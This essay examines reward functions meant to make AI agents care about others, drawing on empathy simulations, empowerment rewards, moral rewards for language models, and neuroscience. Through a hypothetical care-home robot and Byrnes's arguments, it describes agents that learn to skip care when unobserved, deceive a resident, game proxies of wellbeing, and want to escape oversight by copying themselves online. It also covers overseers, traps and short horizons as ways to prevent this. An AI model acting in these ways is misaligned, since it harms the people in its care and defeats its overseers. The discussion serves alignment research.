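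One agent, the possessor, has food. The other, the partner, has none and can't act. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. A high level drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step, and a low level stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

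The possessor's reward is modelled on homeostasis, the process that keeps a living body's internal state within healthy limits. The drive measures how bad the present state is, and the possessor receives reward when its drive falls. The drive is −ln P\*, where P\* is 0.95 when energy is high and 0.05 when it is low, which gives about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the first, the possessor observed only its own energy and only its own drive counted. In the "cognitive empathy" condition it could also see the partner's energy. In the "affective empathy" condition it couldn't see the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive was part of its own:

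D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

The last condition combined the two kinds of empathy.

Possessors in the first condition rarely passed food, and their partners starved. Seeing the partner's hunger made almost no difference. When the partner's drive was part of the possessor's own, the possessor learned to share and both agents survived for long periods. Possessors that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, apparently oversupplying the partner as a precaution. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

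The table uses these numbers to show why. It gives the possessor's expected drive after each action, where lower is better. The calculation is not Yoshida and Man's own, and it covers only the next step.

| Situation | Weight on partner | After eating | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor fed, partner hungry | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Possessor fed, partner hungry | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Both hungry | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
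| Both hungry | 0.5 | 1.55 | 3.02 |

Hunger adds 2.94 to an agent's drive, and the agent holding the food weights its partner's drive by w. If the holder is fed and its partner is hungry, passing the food gives the holder a 10% risk of becoming hungry. This adds 0.1 × 2.94 to its expected drive, while relieving the partner's hunger subtracts w × 2.94, so passing is better when w exceeds 0.1. If both are hungry, passing leaves the holder hungry for certain, so it eats first unless w exceeds 1. At Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, it eats and then passes food on the next step.

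Seeing the partner's energy changes nothing in the rows where the weight is 0. The partner's starvation ends the episode for both agents, but a fed possessor that keeps eating earns no further reward, so it loses nothing. Yoshida and Man had already shown that eating is always best for a possessor concerned only with itself. Cognitive empathy was therefore almost certain to fail in this environment, where the partner can never return a favour. A later experiment is more informative because both agents could move, gather food and rescue each other when one became too weak to walk. Again, only the coupled agents learned to share.

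The coupling is also limited, because the weight sets the most that the agent will give up for the other. The threshold of 0.1 is the possessor's risk of going hungry. If that risk were 60%, a possessor with a weight of 0.5 would, on the one-step calculation, leave its partner hungry.

### Reading need from an expression

In these first experiments, the simulator supplied the partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then replaced it with a signal closer to a facial expression. A fixed network turns each agent's energy into five numbers that the other agent can see. The possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, a decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and adds half of the partner's estimated drive to its own.

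Yoshida and Man tested this in a small grid where the possessor had to carry food to its partner. Pairs with only cognitive empathy survived for about 350 steps. With a trained decoder, pairs with only affective empathy survived for about 2,150 steps on average, and pairs with both kinds for about 2,600 to 2,800. Even an untrained decoder with random settings raised the average above 1,100 steps, which the researchers cannot yet explain.

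The decoder never learns from the partner's actual energy. It works because the same network generates both agents' expressions, an assumption that Yoshida and Man justify by the physical similarity of animals of one species. A care robot lacks that similarity to a resident, so it couldn't learn to read her face from how its own status light dims as its battery runs down. Even between people, similarity isn't always enough, since a resident in pain may smile out of politeness. The robot would need another source to correct its reading, such as her answer when it asks how she is.

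### Giving someone more choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to train an agent to help another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals. The helper earns reward according to how much choice the leader has, measured by the number or variety of states the leader can reach within a certain number of steps. Most goals are easier to reach with more options, so giving the leader more options will often help.

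In one test, the leader could get an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch, although the apple was not part of its reward. In another, the helper shared out three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of them. When the helper shared at random, about 34% of the consumers' attempts to get what they wanted failed. With the reward for choice, 7% to 8% failed, much the same as when the helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences. In a game of tag, helpers trained on the reward for choice protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward, perhaps because the leader's choice changes at every step but the leader is rarely caught.

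When the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, some helpers stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. These helpers measured choice only one step ahead but gave a lot of weight to later rewards. A corridor offers few next moves, so keeping the leader out raised the measured choice. Measuring choice further ahead solved the problem. But Franzmeyer and colleagues could recognise the failure because they knew where the apple was, and a designer who doesn't know what people want may not notice when a helper is blocking them.

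For larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the measure with one that needs less computation, the unpredictability (entropy) of the leader's next move. A leader equally likely to make any of four moves scores ln 4, or 1.39. One that makes its favourite move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time scores 0.17. A person who knows where she is going therefore appears to have little choice, and a helper could in principle raise its own reward by making her hesitate. In the experiments, leaders with higher scores did tend to earn more reward. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are not strictly guaranteed to serve another agent's reward.

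### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the approach to language models that make decisions. They wrote the values into the reward instead of leaving them implicit in people's comparisons of answers. They used versions based on utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences, and on deontology, which judges it by rules. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the general form of the reward as the payoff from the game plus a weight α times a moral score for the action.

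In this game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a rule-based score can avoid the exploitation described earlier. Suppose the rule penalises defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. If the partner is expected to cooperate again, defecting gains 1 point, so with α = 0.5 a penalty of more than 2 points is enough to prevent it in that round. The agent can still protect itself, because the rule allows it to defect against a partner who has just defected.

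Tennant and colleagues report that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had generalised, and that the reward did not depend on the model's reasoning.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* tests a reward for reasoning, in which a second language model marks the first one's moral reasoning from 0 to 4 and the mark replaces the score for the action. Nobody had checked these marks against human moral judgements. They may be unreliable, since according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), language models typically give inconsistent verdicts on moral dilemmas when asked repeatedly. Marking an argument against set criteria may be easier than resolving a dilemma, but if the marks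 varied as much as the verdicts, part of the reward would be random.

Another method uses no reward during training. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes calculating which choices a selfish or a moral utility function recommends, then training GPT-4o to imitate them, though someone still has to write the utility function.

### Who sets the weight?

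In all these experiments the researchers chose the weights, often by picking whatever worked best. McKee and colleagues tried several weights on populations of altruists and kept those that produced the highest total reward, 0.2 in Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup. That seems a reasonable way to tune a program, but it also makes a moral choice to favour the total, and their own equality scores show that a high total can hide inequality. The best-performing settings in Hughes and colleagues' study weighted envy a hundred times as heavily as guilt, which few people would choose as an ideal.

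A weight also means little unless the two rewards are on the same scale. Yoshida and Man's agents use the same drive function, so hunger is equally bad for both. Suppose the designer changed the partner's P\* to 0.99 for high energy and 0.01 for low. Hunger would then add 4.60 to the partner's drive instead of 2.94, and a fed possessor would share once w exceeded 0.064 instead of 0.1, even though the partner was no hungrier than before. Similarly, a care robot that relied on residents' complaints would do more for those who complained loudly.

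Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that with many people, the designer must also choose between the sum and the average of their rewards. Suppose a robot serves 1,000 people, and its reward gives its own task a weight of 1 and theirs a weight of 0.1. If the weight applies to the sum, the people together count 100 times as much as the robot's own task, which it may then neglect. If it applies to the average, each person counts one ten-thousandth as much as the task, and the robot will give up almost nothing for any one of them.

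### Another proxy

The agents in Hughes and colleagues' games can see a running total of every player's reward. A robot has no such total for a person and must rely on her expression, her words, her choices or a judge's score, which are all proxies subject to Goodhart's law.

Suppose Yoshida and Man's possessor had a third action that permanently fixed the partner's expression in the pattern of a fed agent. The decoder would output a drive of 0.05 at every later step, and the possessor could eat all the food itself. Sharing food would score lower, because the partner's real hunger keeps coming back. The partner would starve within ten steps of becoming hungry. Their simulation contains no such action, but an agent in a care home would have many ways to make someone look content, including flattery and sedatives.

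A more accurate measure would reduce this problem, but even a perfect measure of how people feel could lead an agent to act against their wishes. Suppose Ann, who lives in the home, wants to go to her sister's funeral. Going would lower her felt welfare by 20 points over the following days, while an afternoon of films would raise it by 5. The robot could withhold the invitation, but would lose 3 points on its own task. In this example, giving Ann's feelings more weight in the reward leads the robot to deceive her. With a weight of 0.1, the deception gains it 2.5 points, less than the 3 it would lose, so it tells her about the funeral. With a weight of 0.5, the deception gains it 12.5 points, so it withholds the invitation and Ann misses the funeral.

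The food-sharing experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the partner cannot refuse food. Its energy rises whenever the possessor passes it food, and the designer has decided in advance that high energy is good. The same measure would count a resident who was fasting for religious reasons as being in need.

Rewarding choice would protect Ann's option to attend the funeral, but it would fail people who want fewer options. A resident with a gambling problem might ask the staff to keep him away from the casino, and a robot that maximised his choice would keep that option available. A designer could instead reward the robot when people get what they want. Ann's wish to go would then count in full, if the robot knew about it. But the robot could also earn that reward by persuading her to want the films.

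## Does rewarding considerate behaviour produce an agent that cares?

In a simulated game, the program that rewards an agent for another player's welfare has direct access to that player's state. In a care home, a designer can usually reward only what somebody sees or a sensor records. A robot penalised for harming residents therefore receives the same rewards as one penalised for being detected harming them.

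Suppose a resident can't move and will develop pressure sores unless the robot turns her every few hours. Each turn uses time and battery charge, which lowers the robot's reward by 1 point, and the designer subtracts 20 points whenever the staff notice a skipped turn. They notice half of the skipped turns by day but only 2% at night. The table shows the expected reward for one daytime turn and one night-time turn under three rules the robot might learn.

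| Rule | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn her | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Never turn her | −10 | −0.4 | −10.4 |
| Turn her only by day | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

The third rule earns the most reward, although the designer never intended it. A robot that couldn't tell day from night would have to choose between the first two rules, and it would turn her every time, so giving the robot a clock makes her care worse. The designer could penalise the sores, but they take days to appear and can have other causes, so the robot may never connect them with a turn it skipped.

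### Rewarded for going unnoticed

These rewards are behaviour-based: they depend only on outward actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. He counts almost every published reward function as behaviour-based, including game scores and the reward model in RLHF, which is given only the text a language model produces. Curiosity rewards are an exception, because they depend on what the agent finds new.

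Byrnes is mainly concerned with a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. It would plan using a model of the world and learn from reward which plans to value, roughly as he thinks the brain does. He expects the argument to apply to language models too if most of their competence eventually comes from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, in which they learn to predict human text.

Byrnes's argument starts from the premise that no overseer notices everything. An agent learns what a rule forbids partly by breaking it, so it will sometimes break a rule without anyone noticing. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" only some of the time but rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time, and the agent comes to be motivated by the second. Small offences then shade into larger ones, such as flattery into manipulation, or failing to mention a borderline problem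 into covering one's tracks. Finally, the agent wants things that nobody trained it to want. In Byrnes's main example, an AI in a laboratory would want to copy itself secretly onto the internet, because a copy that could gather money and power there would help with almost any goal, whether winning video games or writing a great scientific paper.

The first three steps describe the robot well and are convincing for any agent that can tell which offences will go unnoticed. Byrnes gave the fourth step less emphasis after a reader criticised it. The fifth is the weakest, because a robot that skips turns at night may have learned only that turning people at night isn't worth the effort. It would need something more like a general taste for getting away with things to want to copy itself onto the internet. Byrnes compares this generalisation to that of a child who enjoys being at the top of a play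 structure and then sincerely wants to go to outer space, but only some children generalise like that. He also accepts that training often fails to find strategies that would score highly.

His conclusion is about what the agent wants, not what it will manage to do. Good conduct is therefore weak evidence against it, because an agent would still count as scheming if it behaved perfectly only because it never found a safe opportunity to misbehave.

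### Better overseers and traps

The staff don't have to notice every skipped turn to make the robot do its job. Skipping saves 1 point and the penalty is 20, so turning her earns the robot more reward whenever they would notice more than 5% of skipped turns. One commenter on Byrnes's post makes the same point about AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems, arguing that the overseers need only be good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also objects that Byrnes treats the misbehaving AI as perfectly capable while assuming that any AI on the overseers' side is flawed.

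Byrnes had also argued that the assistants would be scheming too. The commenter answers that people could build up supervision in stages, starting with a trustworthy human and using each well-behaved assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes called this a valid counterargument to his original passage, which he revised, but he still rejects the approach for other reasons. He now grants that good assistants might stop an AI from moving far towards scheming, but maintains that the AI would still want to break the rules whenever it was sure nobody would notice.

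The commenter has the better argument about conduct, since the robot would turn the resident if staff checked more often at night. It would do so only because turning her earned more reward, however, so Byrnes has the better argument about motive. The 5% chance that staff notice a missed turn must also hold in every situation the robot can recognise. If one nurse never checks, a staff average of 30% won't protect residents on her shifts. Raising the penalty above 50 points would make night-time turns worthwhile even at a 2% chance of notice, but no penalty works where the chance is zero.

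Another idea is to set traps, such as a hidden camera in a seemingly unwatched room. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on an AI but doubts that they change what it wants. He imagines a prisoner who has been harshly punished after each of several escape attempts. Then, during a riot, the guards are dead, the door is open and a bus is waiting to take prisoners abroad. Nobody would expect him to stay in his cell, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but did not make him prefer prison. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone becomes more careful about where she buys them, but still likes good ones.

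The prison example is slightly unfair, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. An agent that met traps from the start of its training might never learn that neglect could increase its reward. But the traps would have to catch it before its first few unnoticed acts of neglect, and later training would have to avoid teaching it to tell traps from real opportunities to neglect others.

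Another commenter proposes a reward function that estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, as a rule of thumb, five standard deviations from its estimate of how good an outcome is. An agent would then avoid strange plans until it had found a safe way to learn more about them. This might well prevent some odder forms of reward hacking, but it would do little for the resident. A night on which the robot skipped a turn and nobody noticed produces the same records as any other quiet night, so the reward function's uncertainty estimate would be no higher.

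### Simpler motives and shorter horizons

Byrnes doubts that an agent would learn "look after the residents" rather than "look after the residents unless nobody will notice" just because the first rule is simpler. He argues that reinforcement learning handles exceptions easily, as when an agent playing Pac-Man learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. In a later post, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he also questions whether the honest motive is simpler, since an agent has to model what a person believes both to avoid misleading them and to avoid detection.

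Simplicity could still decide the matter where training provides no evidence either way. But training in the care home does provide evidence, because skipped night-time turns earn 0.6 points more on average than completed ones.

A stronger objection to the fifth step concerns time horizons. The commenter who defended imperfect overseers points out that each reward covers actions over a limited period, which is currently short. Seizing power doesn't increase an agent's reward in training unless the benefits arrive within that period. Byrnes answers that an agent able to plan isn't bound by the length of its training episodes. For example, his ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or even ten, because many valuable tasks take that long.

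Short horizons would probably make a takeover less likely but could make neglect more likely. The robot avoids losing a point as soon as it skips turning a patient, while the sores appear days later. If rewards cover only one shift, a penalty for sores would arrive too late to count, even if the staff noticed every sore.

Byrnes considers two more objections. The first is that a developer could keep an AI too ignorant of its situation to deceive anyone. He accepts that this would work in principle but doubts that such an AI could do much useful work. The second is that companies have a commercial reason to fix reward hacking. He replies that they can train away misconduct they can see, such as the lies told by OpenAI's o3 model, but that the same process does little about misconduct they haven't noticed.

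### Letting users adjust the reward

In "Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose adapting an agent's reward through feedback from its users, so that the designer doesn't have to get the reward right at the outset. If the robot started pouring drinks that nobody wanted, residents would complain and the reward for pouring drinks would fall.

Byrnes objects that an agent can also raise its reward by controlling the feedback. In his example, a capable AI kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good ratings. He invites readers to write any reward function intended to support human well-being and promises to explain how an agent could exploit it.

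He also argues that adjusting a reward function helps only if at least one of the available settings is safe, no matter how many settings there are or how well the system chooses among them.

An advocate of the proposal could reply that no single setting has to be safe forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about repeated small corrections supports this. However, it assumes the agent doesn't interfere with the corrections, and Byrnes is worried about agents that would.

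In the care home, a resident will complain about an unwanted drink, but if she has dementia or sleeps through the night, she may not know that the robot did not turn her in bed. If it woke her to turn her, she might even complain. Her feedback would then reward the neglect. The proposal seems most useful where people quickly notice what is good or bad for them, but an ordinary reward also works fairly well in those cases.

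### How closely should desires follow the reward?

The robot that ran into a pushchair after encountering only standing adults had a correct reward function but had learned the wrong motives. Byrnes describes such goal misgeneralisation as a failure to update the agent's desires. In reward hacking, by contrast, training changes the agent's desires for the worse.

This creates a dilemma about what he calls sculpting, in which training brings an agent's desires ever closer to matching its reward. Too much sculpting makes the agent exploit every error in the reward, while too little leaves it with desires that may not suit new situations.

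Suppose the robot trained only by day at first and learned to value a skipped turn at −10. It starts working nights with this estimate. Now and then it skips a turn as an experiment, loses an average of 0.4 points, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards −0.4. After about 27 skipped turns, the estimate rises above −1 and the robot begins to prefer skipping. If the designer had stopped this learning earlier, the robot would have kept turning the resident at night, and its desires would have matched the designer's purpose better than the reward function did.

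The robot's good habit depended on the order of its training. If it had started on nights, it would have learned to skip turns first, and stopping training early would have preserved the neglect. Byrnes suspects that agents often learn the bad habit first. A person who discovers a lie gets annoyed immediately, so an agent may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns anything about honesty. He therefore doubts that stopping training after a fixed time will work.

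He discusses three ways to block some updates but not others. In one, a developer might find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent's network, make it a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. In another, the agent might protect its own desires, as a person does by avoiding heroin. This helps the designer only if those desires are good.

Both approaches leave the agent applying old concepts to new circumstances. For instance, the robot may have learned that residents are comfortable when it repositions them on schedule, and then have to care for a dying man who wants to be left alone. When people reach the limits of a concept like "comfort", they consult their own feelings about the case. Byrnes thinks an AI without comparable feelings would make mistakes that seem blatant to people, though he admits he has no crisp argument for how bad they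 would be.

The third way is to let the reward depend on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who will give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens he will never meet. Nobody would ever find out, but he refuses because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. By contrast, the robot's reward for an unnoticed skipped turn is zero whatever it knows about the resident. Byrnes thinks that learning shapes this concern when other people are present and doesn't undo it when they are absent. He thinks an AI trained by reinforcement learning needs some reward of this kind, but that this alone won't be enough.

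A commenter asks whether Byrnes's argument against behaviour-based rewards also applies to imperfect rewards for thoughts. If a designer rewarded the internal signs of sincerity, an agent could learn to produce those signs without being sincere. Byrnes partly agrees. He says the argument certainly applies to some of these rewards, such as curiosity, and that he has not yet fully explained why it should not apply to others.

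### Helping at a higher price

If good conduct doesn't reveal a motive, a test might make good conduct require more effort. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. An observer could move the date to another site or lengthen the volunteer's shifts, and see whether the volunteer keeps coming. Animal researchers use a similar method when they make a rat press a lever 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times for each reward and record when it gives up.

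Mao and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated orchard with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees, and succeeded in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The tall agent couldn't tell yellow fruit from red, so the short agent had to show it which fruit to pick. The researchers counted it as help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

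A strip of desert separated the yellow fruit from the red. The tall agent found nothing to eat while crossing it, so a wider desert meant going longer without food in order to help. The agents trained with deserts of various widths up to 15. The researchers then tested them at even widths from 0 to 20, of which only 0 had appeared in training.

The short agent received reward only for its own food. The tall agent also received a penalty for getting ahead, the guilt term from Hughes and colleagues, with a weight β of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest weight consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest weight stopped helping altogether.

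The result is consistent with the idea that stronger concern for others persists when helping requires a greater sacrifice, but the evidence is thin. The study used one tall agent for each weight, and none had a weight of zero. Mao and colleagues say that a fair test would also measure how the same agents respond when a morally neutral task requires a greater sacrifice, because an agent that keeps helping no matter what it gives up may simply be inflexible. They didn't run that comparison, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition.

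A deeper problem with reading the result as evidence of motive is that the guilt term let the tall agent increase its own reward by helping. Each fruit it ate stayed in a running total that faded by 2.5% per step. If a fruit is worth 1 point and the tall agent remains ahead, that fruit eventually adds a total of 40β points in penalties, ignoring discounting, where β is the guilt weight. The total is 30 points at the highest weight and 10 at the lowest. Helping the short agent to eat reduces the gap and so avoids some of these penalties. The agent with the highest weight may therefore have walked furthest because helping spared it the most in penalties.

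The experiment left out a better test, which the volunteer example contains. Moving the date shows why the volunteer helps, while longer shifts show only how much the volunteer will give up. In the orchard, researchers could show the tall agent a false total suggesting that its partner was well fed while the partner was visibly failing to get fruit. If the agent stopped helping, it would have been responding to the total. If it kept helping, it would have learned something about the partner, or at least a habit that didn't depend on the total.

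The robot in the care home shows why the amount of reward an agent gives up to help someone is, by itself, a poor guide to its motive. If the robot were certain that the staff would notice a skipped turn, it would give up as many as 20 points to turn the resident, and it might look devoted to her. To learn about its motive, a tester would have to keep the number of points the same and convince the robot that nobody was watching, which is hard with an agent capable enough to suspect a test.

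### A start from human text

Language models complicate the argument because their training doesn't begin with reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes accepts that today's models aren't ruthless by default. He attributes almost all of their abilities to imitating people in pretraining, and most people aren't ruthless. His argument is therefore considerably weaker for current chat assistants. A model pretrained on millions of descriptions of kindness and neglect doesn't have to learn a concept of care from the staff's penalties.

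Byrnes doesn't expect this protection to last. He says that training on tasks a program can check already produces models that lie and cheat, and that more of it will dilute the influence of pretraining. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent entire new sciences, they would need some test for which new ideas to keep. He thinks that test would amount to an objective, and that pursuing it for long enough would wear away whatever the models had learned from people.

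*Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about how to get reward can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training, if the training tasks are diverse enough.

A simple calculation, separate from that model, shows why a good start may not last. Suppose that after pretraining an agent is 99 times as likely to act from concern as from a wish to go unnoticed, and that each round of training raises the odds of the second motive by 5%. The second motive becomes the more likely one after 95 rounds. If the initial ratio were 9,999 to 1, about a hundred times higher, this would take 189 rounds, only about twice as long.

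The calculation assumes that the reward favours going unnoticed and that nothing counteracts it. One commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post thinks developers could counteract it by continuing character training, which teaches a model a set of values, throughout the model's later learning. In the calculation, an opposing influence of equal strength in each round would keep the odds where they started. The commenter thinks such measures have a more than 50% chance of keeping the models nice, but is less confident about superintelligence. Others suggest that a model might interpret new experience through the values it already has, as people often do, and that goal-directed agents built from imitations of people might retain human-like goals.

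These suggestions are plausible, and Byrnes's prediction depends heavily on his view that language models can't make open-ended discoveries unless they come to be ruled by an objective. His critics don't share that view. One of them also notes that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language-model training. This trend weakens Byrnes's claim that the models owe almost everything to imitation, but it also makes them more like the agents he worries about.

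Developers can also try to change what a model learns from its own misconduct. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, hoping it will learn the shortcut without learning to enjoy breaking rules. A commenter on Byrnes's first post suggests studying whether this works as a rough substitute for rewarding thoughts. If the care-home robot had permission during training to skip turning the resident, it might be less likely to cheat elsewhere, but it would still have practised not turning her.

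Character training has a similar problem if it scores only what the model writes, because a model that has only learned to sound caring would get the same score as one that cares.

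## How do people come to care about others if the brain learns from reward?

A night nurse turns a resident who can't move, although nobody will check and she would rather sit down. The care-home robot, whose rewards depended on what the staff noticed, learned to skip that task. If the nurse's brain also learns from reward, then learning from reward can produce someone who cares. This is why Byrnes takes people as his model. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes the brain as having a reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and he observes that this function leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms.

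This would show only that at least one reward function, in one kind of learner with a human upbringing, can lead to other-regarding values. It wouldn't show that a reward based only on outward behaviour is enough, because the human reward function may not be of that kind. It also wouldn't show that the result is reliable, since some nurses neglect their patients. The premise that the brain does reinforcement learning is itself controversial, as Byrnes agreed when a reader asked why anyone believes it. He said that much of the controversy is about how broadly to define reinforcement learning.

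The philosopher and cognitive scientist Chandra Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that learning has a further limit, because it can change what an agent expects to bring reward but not the reward function, which sets the standard for learning. Nobody is born loving the Detroit Lions, an American football team. On his account, a child innately finds some things rewarding, such as time with his father and displays of athleticism, and the team becomes rewarding through them. If people work like this, concern for others also has to grow from something in the innate reward function that responds to other people.

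### Vicarious reward

Vicarious reward is reward that a person gets because something good has happened to someone else. Brain imaging provides some evidence for it. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) summarises studies of the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions that become more active when people expect something more valuable. Both regions respond to food, money and attractive faces, and also to social gains and moral outcomes. Their activity also helps predict how people will trade these goods off against each other.

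To learn on someone else's behalf, the brain would also need an error signal. Suppose the nurse expects a new pillow to give a resident 5 points of comfort, and the resident seems to get 8. The error of +3 could make the nurse more likely to choose that pillow again, just as it would if the comfort were her own. Researchers can look for such signals by scanning people's brains while they learn, by trial and error, which of two symbols earns money for a stranger. This is a cleaner test than one that uses a social gain such as praise, because praise benefits the person being scanned.

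Even a clear brain signal would leave the motive uncertain. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) warns that brain activity that rises with value may reflect attention or preparation for action rather than value itself. Someone who seems to enjoy a stranger's winnings may also be enjoying her own generosity instead.

### Does the brain use one currency?

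Some researchers think the brain compares all options on a single scale of value, a "common currency", because the same brain regions respond to money and to moral outcomes. If so, the nurse's brain can weigh her concern for the resident against the discomfort of her sore feet, and the strength of that concern is a quantity much like the weight w in a prosocial reward.

Sripada argues that the brain would struggle without such a scale. To compare ten goods directly, it would need an exchange rate for each of the 45 pairs, whereas with a common scale it would need only ten values. He also points out that reinforcement learning models account for many findings about attention, working memory and choice.

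Hayden and Niv reply that people can often choose without calculating values. Someone who is extremely thirsty will take an orange over a car without calculating the value of either. In harder cases people often use heuristics, such as comparing options on one attribute and moving to the next only if they can't choose based on the first.

Some learning algorithms also don't store values for actions. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An algorithm that adjusts its tendencies to act may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those weights don't record that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

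People sometimes behave as though they had learned this way. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one. They tended to pick the less punishing option, which was the better of its own pair, although the other was clearly worth more. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test for a common currency. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this test.

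Sripada answers that an algorithm without stored values still needs a total reward to determine which actions to strengthen. The common currency is then used during learning, even if it isn't used at the moment of choice. He makes a similar argument about heuristics, which people seem to select according to how well each has worked for them before, but he concedes that a person following a heuristic isn't choosing directly by the value of the options. Other critics reject a universal scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* proposes that people can compare options only with respect to some particular value, which may depend on their current goals or state.

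Sripada's argument about learning is convincing for any brain that learns from reward, since such a brain needs some way to register whether a result was better or worse. But the argument is compatible with much of what the critics say about choice. The nurse may have learned from a single reward signal and still not treat the resident as something to trade off against other goods when she decides to turn her. So the feeling that some things can't be traded off is weak evidence against scalar reward as an account of how people learn.

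### Several systems in one moral judgement

Brains seem to have several systems for guiding action. A model-based system predicts what an action will lead to. A model-free system stores how well the action has turned out before, and a Pavlovian system reacts to cues such as a cry of pain. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have each explained moral judgement using more than one of these systems.

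This kind of explanation can account for conflicting moral reactions. When the nurse gives a painful but necessary injection, her model-based system favours it because the patient will recover. Her past experience of hurting people makes her reluctant, and she may flinch at the patient's cry. She might even hesitate to jab a realistic dummy. A manager who signs a form to reduce night staffing hears no cry and does nothing that resembles hurting someone, so only a prediction of the consequences could stop him.

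*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* notes that competing decision-making systems seem incompatible with a single currency. Sripada proposes that the brain can also assign a value to relying on each system. He cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people used model-based control more when accuracy earned larger rewards, but only where it improved accuracy. These experiments are evidence about decisions in general, and moral decisions may not follow the same pattern.

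Like the robot's habit of waiting for pedestrians, a stored aversion to hurting people would fade with further learning unless something kept reinforcing it. Byrnes has a detailed hypothesis about what that might be.

### A learner with a built-in teacher

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards.

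A person learns concepts such as "friend" and "jealous" during her lifetime, so the steering part cannot have built into it which pattern of neurons will stand for which concept. It must still respond when she realises that her friend is unhappy. Byrnes suggests that it does so in the following steps.

Simple innate detectors respond to faces, voices and the way people walk, and switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of a person". Other circuits learn to predict the steering part's reactions from what the cortex is thinking, so the signal can also come on when the other person is absent. When the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment must belong to the other person, and the steering part can turn it into reward or punishment.

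The kind of reward this produces depends on whether your brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) names four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want her to be happy | Approval reward: I want her to think well of me |
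| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want him to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward is a form of vicarious reward, but it can lead a person to ignore suffering as well as relieve it. The nurse can end her discomfort by helping the resident or by thinking about something else. She might also persuade herself that the resident is fine, or is hardly a person any more. Such self-deception is the human equivalent of taping a picture over the camera. Byrnes thinks people resist ignoring suffering partly because of approval reward, since they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion.

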